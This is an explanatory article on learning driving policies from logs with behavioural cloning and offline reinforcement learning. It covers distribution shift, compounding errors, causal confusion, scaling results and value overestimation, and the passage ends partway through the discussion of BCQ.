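# Offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning from driving logs: when each works and why both fail in unfamiliar places

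## What does it mean to learn driving from logs, and what can be unfamiliar to the learner?

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides, several times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake and where to steer. Engineers can write its rules by hand, or a program can learn them from data. The usual data are driving logs, which are recordings of cars on public roads and the traffic around them. Logs are attractive because a policy can learn from them without experimenting in real traffic, where a half-trained policy would endanger people.

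Imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning are two families of methods for learning a driving policy from logs. Imitation learning copies the recorded driver. Offline reinforcement learning assigns rewards to the recorded driving and learns which behaviour led to good outcomes, with no new driving during training. Either kind of policy can fail when it encounters something missing from the logs, which may be a manoeuvre, a situation created by its own actions, or a place. A remedy for one of these may not help with the others.

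### What a driving log holds

Some logs keep raw sensor data, meaning camera images and the distance measurements of a laser scanner (lidar). Others, including the Waymo Open Motion Dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, largely keep what software has extracted from the sensors. As described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the Waymo dataset records the position, heading, size and velocity of every tracked vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist ten times a second, and flags the moments when the sensors could not see it. It also includes traffic light states and a map of lane centres, road edges, stop signs and crosswalks. A standard window covers one second of history and eight seconds of future, according to Waymo's *Motion* specification. One of the tracks belongs to the recording car, and a policy learns to copy or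 improve on that track.

The log does not record where the driver wanted to go, so researchers infer the route from what the driver did next. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) marks every path that follows the same road as the recorded car. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) gives the policy ten points from the driver's future path. This provides more information, because the points show both the turn and roughly the line the driver took through it.

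Pedal and steering-wheel positions are missing too, so researchers recover them from the car's motion. Fu and colleagues model the car as a bicycle with one steered wheel. Acceleration is the change in speed between consecutive samples divided by the time between them, and steering curvature is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled. A car that slows from 15 to 14.8 metres per second in a tenth of a second has braked at 2 m/s². It travelled 1.49 metres in that time, so if its heading turned by 0.01 radians, it was following a curve with a radius of about 150 metres. When Fu and colleagues replayed the recovered commands through the same bicycle model, the simulated car stayed within 4 centimetres of the recorded path on average.

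Dividing by such a short time magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 m/s in the recorded speed becomes an error of 1 m/s² in the acceleration, so Guillen-Perez clips the recovered values to a physically plausible range. Waymo's software also smooths the tracks after the drive, using later frames as well as earlier ones. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found too few short gaps and abrupt decelerations in it. They acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the years and cities compared, since the footage dates from 2023 and the logs from before 2021. Whatever the cause, the dataset contains few examples of hard braking, which a policy might have to learn from it.

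### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 30 metres behind another doing 10 m/s. The *state* is everything the decision may depend on, including both speeds, the gap, the lanes and the lights. The *action* is an acceleration and a steering angle. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

The *behaviour policy* is whatever human driver or program produced the recorded data. Waymo describes its dataset as an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and autonomous driving, so a policy that copies it partly copies an older generation of Waymo's software.

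A *reward* is a number that rates each moment. Logs don't contain rewards, so the designer computes them afterwards. Guillen-Perez rewards progress along the route, penalises harsh acceleration and turning, and adds a safety penalty that grows once the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds. In the example, the gap closes at 5 m/s, so a collision is six seconds away and the safety penalty is zero. If the driver holds speed for another 3.5 seconds, the gap shrinks to 12.5 metres and the penalty begins. Fu and colleagues instead penalise only collisions and leaving the road. Two policies trained by reinforcement learning on the same log may therefore be optimised for different aims.

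The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Guillen-Perez sets it to 0.95 per tenth of a second, which makes the policy fairly short-sighted. A penalty 3.5 seconds ahead counts for $0.95^{35}$, or about 17 per cent, of its full weight, and a collision six seconds ahead counts for under 5 per cent.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards:

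$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The *Q-function*, or critic, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same sum for a car that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Its value therefore depends on how $\pi$ drives after the first action. If $\pi$ drives competently, holding speed for one more tenth of a second barely reduces the value, because $\pi$ will brake at the next step. If $\pi$ never brakes, the first action hardly matters, and the values of holding speed and braking are both very low.

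### Two ways to use the same log

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same recording with a reward added.

| | Behavioural cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | States and the expert's actions | States, actions, rewards and the states that followed |
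| Optimises | Closeness to the recorded action | Expected sum of discounted rewards |
| New driving during training | None | None |

Suppose the log shows twenty drivers approaching a slower car, and fifteen ease off early while five brake late and hard. A cloned policy that minimises squared error will learn roughly the average of the two, which may be a braking force that none of the drivers used. A policy trained on reward can prefer easing off early, because the data include the penalties that follow late braking.

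But to improve on the recorded drivers, offline reinforcement learning has to estimate the results of choices that none of them made. Levine and colleagues call these counterfactual queries, and the estimates can be far too high.

### The datasets and simulators

Most experiments in this field use a few public test beds. One is CARLA, a graphical simulator with artificial towns and computer-controlled traffic. It renders camera images and allows unlimited trial and error, but Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards learning-based planning* that it lacks the realism of actual maps and road users.

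The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds 574 hours of driving, cut into 103,354 segments that Waymo selected for their interactions, such as merges and unprotected turns. Waymo lists the locations as San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Detroit and Seattle. Waymax, the simulator Waymo built on these logs, moves boxes on a map and produces no camera images.

nuPlan combines a dataset with a simulator of its own. Its 1,282 hours come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and human drivers did all the driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues wanted it so because a planner trained on automated driving may pick up its less desirable habits.

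nuScenes is much smaller, at 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that they come from Boston and Singapore, in varied weather and at different times of day. On top of it Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built a simulator for policies that drive from camera images. A neural network reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would see from the car's new position. The policy plans a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, a vehicle model moves the car, and the cycle begins again. The simulator can also insert a vehicle that stands in the lane, drifts into it head-on or crosses it from the side, timed to cause a crash in about four seconds unless the policy reacts.

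### Four training regimes

Papers speak of learning to drive "from data" under four arrangements that differ in what the learner may try out.

Training on human logs alone is the strictest. Guillen-Perez works this way: both the cloned policies and the reinforcement learner train on Waymo's recordings, and the simulator serves only to test them. (With Waymo's data, "human" needs the qualification above.)

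A fixed dataset can also come from a simulator. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) ran several imperfect policies in NeuroNCAP. Some were imitation-trained planners with random noise added to their planned paths, and one picked manoeuvres at random. The researchers then trained a new policy on the recorded successes, collisions and departures from the route, without further simulation. Such data contain many crashes, whereas ordinary road logs contain almost none.

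In log playback, the learner drives a car inside a recorded scene while all other road users repeat their recorded motion, regardless of what the learner does. The learner's actions still produce new states and rewards. Fu and colleagues trained an agent this way for 30 million steps.

With free online interaction, the learner can try any action and the surrounding traffic responds. This is possible in CARLA, and in Waymax when a rule controls the other cars.

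Only training on human logs or on a fixed simulated dataset is offline. A strong result from log playback is not evidence for offline reinforcement learning, even if it used many real logs, because the learner could test its guesses and correct them.

How well an agent avoids collisions also depends on the traffic it trained in. Fu and colleagues trained one agent among rule-driven cars that brake to avoid a collision, and it collided in 6.5 per cent of tests among such cars. Its collision rate was 25 per cent among cars that replayed recorded movements and did not give way, compared with about 9 per cent for an agent trained among those cars. Their explanation is that the first agent had little need to learn to avoid collisions, because the other cars braked for it.

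### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

The same distinction applies when researchers test a finished policy. In open-loop evaluation, the policy receives a recorded moment and proposes a plan, and the score measures how far the plan is from what the driver did. The next moment comes from the recording, whatever the policy proposed. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator carries out the plan, and the policy has to continue from wherever that leaves the car.

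A policy that always brakes a little too late behind the slower car can score well in open loop, because each new recorded moment restores the safe gap that the human driver kept. In closed loop, the effects of braking late add up. Open-loop scores can also be misleadingly low, because a safe overtaking manoeuvre counts as a large error if the recorded driver chose to stay behind.

Ljungbergh and colleagues found that two camera-based planners with good open-loop results on nuScenes failed badly in NeuroNCAP's closed-loop scenarios. However, those scenarios are designed to be near-crashes, while the open-loop benchmark contains normal driving without collisions, so the drop in performance does not measure the effect of closing the loop alone.

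Closed-loop tests also differ in how the other road users behave. Under log playback, a learned car that brakes earlier than the recorded one may be hit from behind by a car that cannot respond. nuPlan and Waymax therefore offer reactive cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. This formula sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the vehicle ahead and their relative speed. Karnchanachari and colleagues apply it only to vehicles, so pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the log. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) consider these rule-driven cars too uniform, and in *nuPlan-R* they replace them with learned ones.

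### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

Machine-learning papers use "out-of-distribution" for anything unlike the training data. For a driving policy, the term covers three situations, and what follows relies on the distinction between them.

*Action shift* occurs when the policy considers actions that the data do not show in the current state. For example, the logs may contain many recordings of a car 30 metres behind a slower one, and in all of them the driver braked or eased off. An offline reinforcement learner may still assign a value to swerving onto the verge, though no recording shows what happens next. Levine and colleagues explain that this harms training, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates for such actions. Behavioural cloning does not have this problem because it never compares alternative actions.

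*Covariate shift* means that the policy's own errors take it to states that the expert rarely visited. For example, the policy might brake slightly late several times in a row, until it is 8 metres behind the slower car and still closing at 5 m/s. The town, the weather and the slower car all match the data, but careful drivers rarely let the gap get that small, so the log contains few examples of how to recover. For the standard value-based methods that Levine and colleagues review, this shift harms the policy only once it drives, because training uses only states from the log.

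*Scene shift* means that the driving environment itself differs from the training data. Among nuPlan's four cities, for example, traffic keeps left in Singapore, cars double-park in Boston, and Pittsburgh has its own custom about who goes first in a left turn. A policy trained in one of these cities would face unfamiliar conditions in the others from the start, before it had made any error. The dataset also leaves out night driving and heavy rain.

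A new scene can be hard to detect, as when it rains. Suppose the gap is again 30 metres and the speeds are 15 and 10 m/s, but the road is wet and the tyres grip less. The state that Guillen-Perez gives to the policy includes speeds, nearby road users, lanes, route and signals, but not the weather. The policy would receive the same numbers as on a dry day, and braking that was early enough then may now be too late. A policy with cameras would receive a different image, but nothing in dry-weather logs connects that image with a longer stopping distance.

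A scene shift can lead to a covariate shift. For example, a policy that brakes late in the rain ends up with a small gap behind the car ahead, which the expert rarely left. The right fix still depends on the original cause, because more examples of recovery on dry roads would not teach the policy how long it takes to stop on a wet one.

Many results use the word "unseen" in a way that obscures the distinction. Guillen-Perez reports that the offline reinforcement learner generalises to 1,000 unseen scenarios. These scenarios are new to the policy, but they come from the validation split of the same Waymo dataset and cover the same six locations. Success on them is evidence of how the policy copes with its own errors, but it is little evidence of how the policy would drive in a city outside the dataset.

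## Why does a policy that copies good drivers go wrong when it drives?

A policy trained by behavioural cloning can predict a good driver's actions accurately on recorded drives and still drive badly. The main reason is covariate shift. The policy's first small errors take the car into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors. The policy may also respond to the wrong cues, and its training does not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. These problems can all occur on a familiar road in familiar weather.

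### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a cloned policy's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result and its assumptions. A drive lasts $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The cost might be 1 whenever the car is off the road, for example, and 0 otherwise. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a drive and $\pi^*$ is the expert, then

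$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the probability of a mistake, and the other from what can follow it. Until the policy makes its first mistake, it stays in states that the expert also visits, so the error rate $\epsilon$ applies and the probability of at least one mistake over $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, and an error rate measured on the expert's states gives no guarantee there. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs the full cost at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$.

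A nine-second drive with ten decisions a second has $T = 90$ decisions. If the error rate is 0.001, the probability of a mistake during the drive is at most 9 per cent. A mistake adds at most 90 to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 8.1. Halving the error rate halves this bound, but doubling the length of the drive quadruples it to 32.4.

If the policy has the same error rate in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, as Ross and colleagues prove. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the bound falls from 8.1 to 0.09. If the expert would need two seconds at full cost to recover, $u$ is about 20 and the bound is 1.8. If nobody could undo the mistake, as when the car has pulled out in front of a lorry, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound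 back to 8.1.

These figures are upper bounds. A policy reaches 8.1 only if its mistakes come at the start of the drive and it never recovers. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive, the same reasoning gives about 4.1, because less of the drive remains after a later mistake. On a real road, a slight steering error usually leaves the car in its lane, where the policy has plenty of examples. The theorem also counts each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between braking and not braking better than a steering angle, since a predicted angle almost never matches the expert's exactly.

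### Asking the expert for corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a policy on the states it reaches itself. The first policy learns to copy a recording of an expert driving. That policy then drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them and repeats the cycle.

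One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear model predicted it from a 25-by-19-pixel image five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. Cloning had the same problem in the game Super Mario Bros., where the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the data did not show how to get free.

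DAgger needs an expert it can query during training, and a fixed driving log does not provide one. The log records what a driver did 30 metres behind a slower car, but not what that driver would have done after the policy had let the gap shrink to 8 metres. Finding out would take new driving or simulation, plus someone to label the results. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) notes that it may also be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy creates.

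Another option is to disturb the expert during recording. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to some of the expert's actions can stop errors from compounding exponentially, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The recordings then include the expert's corrections, so nobody has to ask the expert for them afterwards. But this too requires new recordings, so it doesn't help with an existing log.

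### Learning from the wrong cue

Suppose a policy sees the road and the dashboard, and the dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a policy can achieve a low training error by braking when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. If a pedestrian steps out while this policy is driving, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the policy does not brake. When the same network is trained with the dashboard covered, it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues use this example to explain *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

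The same problem arises in real cars without a dashboard light, because a car's recent motion shows what the driver was already doing. A car that was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking now, so a policy that sees this motion can predict most recorded actions by continuing whatever the car was doing. A policy that relies on this will fail when a driver would do something new, such as starting to brake for a red light.

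De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies had the same architecture and learned from overhead views of the road by cloning an expert's driving with some disturbances added. One policy also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
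| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy that saw past positions predicted the recordings better but drove much worse. The collision counts vary too widely to prove much by themselves, but the policy without past positions did better on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler tasks when they added the previous action to the input. In Pong, this lowered both the prediction error on held-out demonstrations and the policy's score when it played.

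Collecting more of the same driving may not help, because the misleading cue predicts the driver's actions just as well in the new recordings. Some of the confused policies in these simpler tasks needed many more demonstrations to catch up, and others never did. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the subset that reflects the expert's real reasons. Finding it requires querying an expert or running trials in the environment, so a fixed log is again not enough.

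### Equal errors with unequal consequences

A cloning loss measures how far the policy's output is from the recorded one, regardless of the consequences. Suppose a planned path runs 30 centimetres to the right of the driver's path. On an empty road this is harmless, but if the driver passed a van parked on the right with 20 centimetres to spare, the car would hit the van. The squared error is 0.09 square metres in both cases, so training weights both errors equally.

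Dangerous moments are also rare in the data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses NVIDIA recordings in which 91.8 per cent of the examples show a car keeping its lane, 5.2 per cent a turn and 3 per cent a lane change. The average error on such data mostly measures how well a policy keeps its lane.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) made one of the first serious attempts to solve these problems with recorded data alone. At Waymo, they trained a planner called ChauffeurNet on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the map, the route, the traffic lights and the surrounding road users, and it predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. When trained by plain cloning alone, it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them, even where there was room to pass.

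Bansal and colleagues created the missing recovery examples artificially. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original path. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. They also added losses that penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users or the area off the road. In effect, these losses give the policy information about which errors are dangerous, which the recorded actions alone cannot provide.

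Two further changes reduced the policy's reliance on copying. The researchers hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples. Otherwise, they explain, the network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. In the final version, they also used what they call imitation dropout, which switches off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, leaving only the other losses.

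They then added the changes one at a time and tested each version in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. All versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following, but their results differed on the harder tests.

| Training | Recovers after starting off-centre on a curve | Hits a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with past motion sometimes hidden | Never | About half the time |
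| The same plus altered paths | In the slower half of the tests | About half the time |
| The same plus additional losses | In the slower half of the tests | About half the time |
| The same with the imitation loss at half weight | Always | About half the time |
| Additional losses with imitation dropout | Always | 10 per cent |

The altered paths taught the policy to return to its lane, but it learned to avoid the parked car reliably only when the other losses could override imitation. The final version was not the best in every situation, and behind a slow car it sometimes tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. With 20 tests per situation, small differences between versions mean little, but the change from never recovering to always recovering is large.

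The final version also had a larger open-loop error than plain cloning, although it drove far better. It later drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it could not yet fully compete with conventional motion planning. Their method is also harder to apply to a policy that drives from cameras, because moving a car in a drawing is easy, but a camera policy would need a new image from the altered position.

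### Can cloning avoid the quadratic cost?

A natural objection is that the quadratic bound describes a worst case that better training could avoid. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is partly right. The older argument adds up the error rates of all the steps to bound the probability of a mistake anywhere in the drive. Foster and colleagues bound that probability directly, for a policy trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ possible policies and has $n$ demonstrations, the extra cost is of order

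$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

whereas the older analysis gives $T^2$ in place of $T$. Roughly speaking, a longer drive gives the policy more chances to make a mistake, but a longer demonstration also gives the learner more chances to rule out a bad policy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task became longer. They also prove that, without further assumptions, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this.

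The result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and a set of possible policies that includes the expert. Modern networks usually meet the second condition, but driving logs may not meet the other two. Different drivers behave differently in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues find that when the expert varies like this, the quadratic growth in error returns unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Drivers also react to things the log may omit, such as a pedestrian's glance, so no policy trained on the log can match them exactly.

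This last condition may matter most. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that see only part of the state and found that the errors of cloned policies grew strongly with task length, while those of DAgger policies grew less. The results suggest that the more fundamental cause may be the policy's inability to represent the expert rather than a shortage of data. If so, adding more logs that lack the same information would not solve the problem.

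Steering and acceleration are continuous, which creates another difficulty. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For illustration, an error that grows by 5 per cent at each step is about 80 times as large after 90 steps. Their proof uses pairs of artificial systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the expert's data. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so a policy that imitates closely will go wrong in one of them.

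This holds even if each system would settle down by itself after a disturbance. It also holds for offline reinforcement learning if all the data come from the expert, so adding a reward does not remove the problem unless the data also change. However, these are worst cases, not models of a car, and the proof covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning can avoid the problem if the expert's data are varied enough or the policy has a more complex form.

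One such form is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this stops errors from growing exponentially in systems that settle down by themselves, because the policy cannot keep reacting to the effects of its own errors. Chunking may also help in practice for other reasons. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies for 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Policies that chose one action at a time from a slightly outdated observation did as well as those that used chunks. The demonstrators' actions were also easier to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier than from the current view.

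### What recent imitation planners do

Recent driving planners use far more data than ChauffeurNet and represent actions differently. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a family of Waymo models on 447,000 hours of human driving, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. Much like language models, these models predict the next tokens from the previous ones. Each token, called a motion token, is a small displacement from a fixed vocabulary, and the models predict tokens for up to eight road users. Because each token has its own probability, a model can treat passing on the left and passing on the right as separate options instead of averaging them.

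Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that tokens may also reduce compounding error, because they hide small inaccuracies. But according to the theory in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), a vocabulary of tokens learned from data can fit the expert's recordings well and still cause much larger errors when the policy acts. Dividing the range of actions into simple bins is safer.

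The Waymo planner samples 128 possible paths and chooses the one that is closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment that favours progress along the route. This makes it unlikely to choose an unusual path. The car follows the chosen path for only a tenth of a second before the planner starts again, so the planner does not use action chunking when it drives. Frequent replanning lets it correct an error quickly, but only if it has learned what to do in the new state. The selection rule has no separate penalty for collisions, so the planner's caution has to come from the human driving it learned from.

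Baniodeh and colleagues tested the planners in 30-second simulations, in which some road users replayed their recorded motion and others followed learned policies. They counted a failure when the planner caused a collision or progressed much faster or slower than the human driver had, so the measure reflects resemblance to human driving as well as safety. Failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computation for training, enlarging the model and dataset together. The decline followed a power law, with each doubling of computation removing a similar fraction of the avoidable failures.

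Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA got a less encouraging result. They used datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours to train a planner that drives from camera images. Its open-loop error kept falling as the data grew, but slowly at the end, and doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error three seconds ahead from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped increasing at about one kilometre, once the dataset reached 256 hours. The tests used just two motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane.

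Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared models with different designs. That cannot fully explain the NVIDIA result, where the plateau appeared as the data grew and the design stayed the same. But the Waymo and NVIDIA planners differ in many other ways. Waymo's receives a map, tracked road users and five seconds of history, and it learned from about 55 times as much driving as is in NVIDIA's largest dataset. NVIDIA's was trained on real images but tested on simulated ones. Naumann and colleagues also left out the car's past path to make the network learn from the road, although they kept the car's acceleration, which still shows whether it is braking.

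Other evidence suggests that more data can stop helping. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that open-loop error followed a power law, while closed-loop driving did not improve indefinitely. It attributes the planner's poor compliance with traffic rules partly to causal confusion. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned policies improved in closed-loop simulation as the researchers added training scenes, but approached a plateau after about 20,000. The plateaus came at very different amounts of data, so they probably depend on the model and the test as well as on imitation itself.

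The content of the additional data may matter more than its quantity. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that closed-loop success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy reaches when it acts. Naumann and colleagues likewise attribute their plateau partly to covariate shift. Neither larger planning networks nor altered training images helped. For future work, they suggest adding examples of steering back to the lane centre from near-failures, as DAgger would, or training the policy in closed loop.

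## How does offline reinforcement learning get more out of the same logs?

A cloned policy learns what drivers did in each state, while offline reinforcement learning also uses what happened afterwards. If a driver holds speed for too long and then has to brake hard, the log contains both the harsh braking and the seconds that led up to it, so the learner can penalise the earlier decision for the braking. It can also combine good parts of different drives. Both advantages come from a calculation called the Bellman backup. But the same calculation can overrate manoeuvres no driver tried, and offline methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

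### Passing consequences back in time

The critic learns from transitions. Each one consists of a state $s$, the recorded action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For the best possible policy, Levine and colleagues write the Q-function as

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An untrained critic's estimates do not satisfy this relationship. A Bellman backup calculates what the action's value should be from the critic's current estimates, then moves the critic's estimate for that action towards the result. Training repeats this over the whole log many times.

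Suppose a driver holds speed for three steps behind a slower car and then brakes so hard that the reward is −10. The driver's other rewards are zero, all values start at zero, and for now the maximum covers only actions in the log. The first round of backups lowers the value of the hard braking to −10. With a discount of 0.95, the second round lowers the value of holding speed one step earlier to −9.5, and the next two rounds lower the values for the two steps before that to about −9.0 and −8.6. Holding speed at the start now has a low value, even though its immediate reward was zero. If another driver eased off in that starting state, received a reward of −1 and had no later penalties, easing off has a higher value of −1.

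Backups can also join parts of different drives, which researchers call *stitching*. Suppose two drivers catch up with a slower car, and both reach the same state, 15 metres behind it and at its speed. Ignoring the discount, their rewards are:

| | Catching up | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | Eases off early: −1 | Stays behind: 2 | 1 |
| Driver B | Brakes late: −5 | Overtakes safely: 6 | 1 |
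| Learned policy | Eases off early: −1 | Overtakes safely: 6 | 5 |

In the shared state, the maximum selects overtaking, with a value of 6. The backup passes that value to the earlier actions that led there, including driver A's decision to ease off early. The resulting policy earns 5, although neither recorded drive earned more than 1. This works only if the two drives pass through the same state, or through states close enough that the critic gives them similar values.

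Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, show why the backups have to be repeated. They use a U-shaped maze with a reward at one end, where a quarter of all moves send the agent to a random place. The data contain one direct route and 99 random walks. One method estimated the value of the recorded behaviour and improved on it only once. Because most of that behaviour was random, the estimated values fell almost to zero a short way from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. Repeated backups that favoured the best recorded actions produced nearly correct values and a much better policy.

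### How the maximum picks out errors

So far the maximum has covered only logged actions, but in ordinary Q-learning it covers every action the car could take. A neural network gives each action a value, even if the log contains no example of it. Suppose the critic gives braking a value of 2, holding speed 1 and swerving 5, but no driver in the log swerved in this state. The maximum selects the 5, which is a guess, and the backup passes it to the previous state as if it were an observed outcome.

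In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this problem extrapolation error. The estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum tends to select one that is too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently and with equal probability 1 too high or 1 too low. The largest estimate is then 1 unless all ten are too low, which happens about once in a thousand cases. If every backup adds an error of 1, the errors accumulate to 19 at a discount of 0.95.

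In online reinforcement learning, the agent corrects such mistakes by trying the overrated action and learning its actual value. An offline agent can't try the action, so the mistakes go uncorrected. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents with the same standard algorithm on the same data at the same time, but only one of them controlled the robot that collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial.

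The offline agent failed to learn even when it was given a million transitions from a trained expert. It soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. This matters for driving because a log of careful drivers also covers a narrow range of actions in each state.

A common precaution is to train several critics and use the lowest of their estimates. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this on three Hopper datasets by comparing each policy's predicted value with the reward it earned. Even the lowest of 20 estimates was too high by about 2,500 to 885,000. Critics trained on the same data can make the same errors, so their estimates may be similar even for an action that is missing from that data.

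### Staying near the recorded driver

One remedy is to restrict which actions the policy may choose, as Fujimoto and colleagues did with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model learns which actions are typical in each state and proposes $n$ of them. A second network may adjust each proposal by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the resulting action with the highest Q-value. BCQ is behavioural cloning when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as $n$ and $\Phi$ become large.

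In the example, the generative model would propose braking and holding speed but rarely swerving, so the false 5 would seldom enter the comparison. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which makes the policy less likely to choose actions that lead to states the logs cover poorly.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that an action in a given state always has the same result, which is not true of traffic. In their experiments, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every dataset. For one dataset, they replaced an expert's actions with random ones 30 per cent of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert, while cloning did badly. On clean expert data, cloning did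 best.

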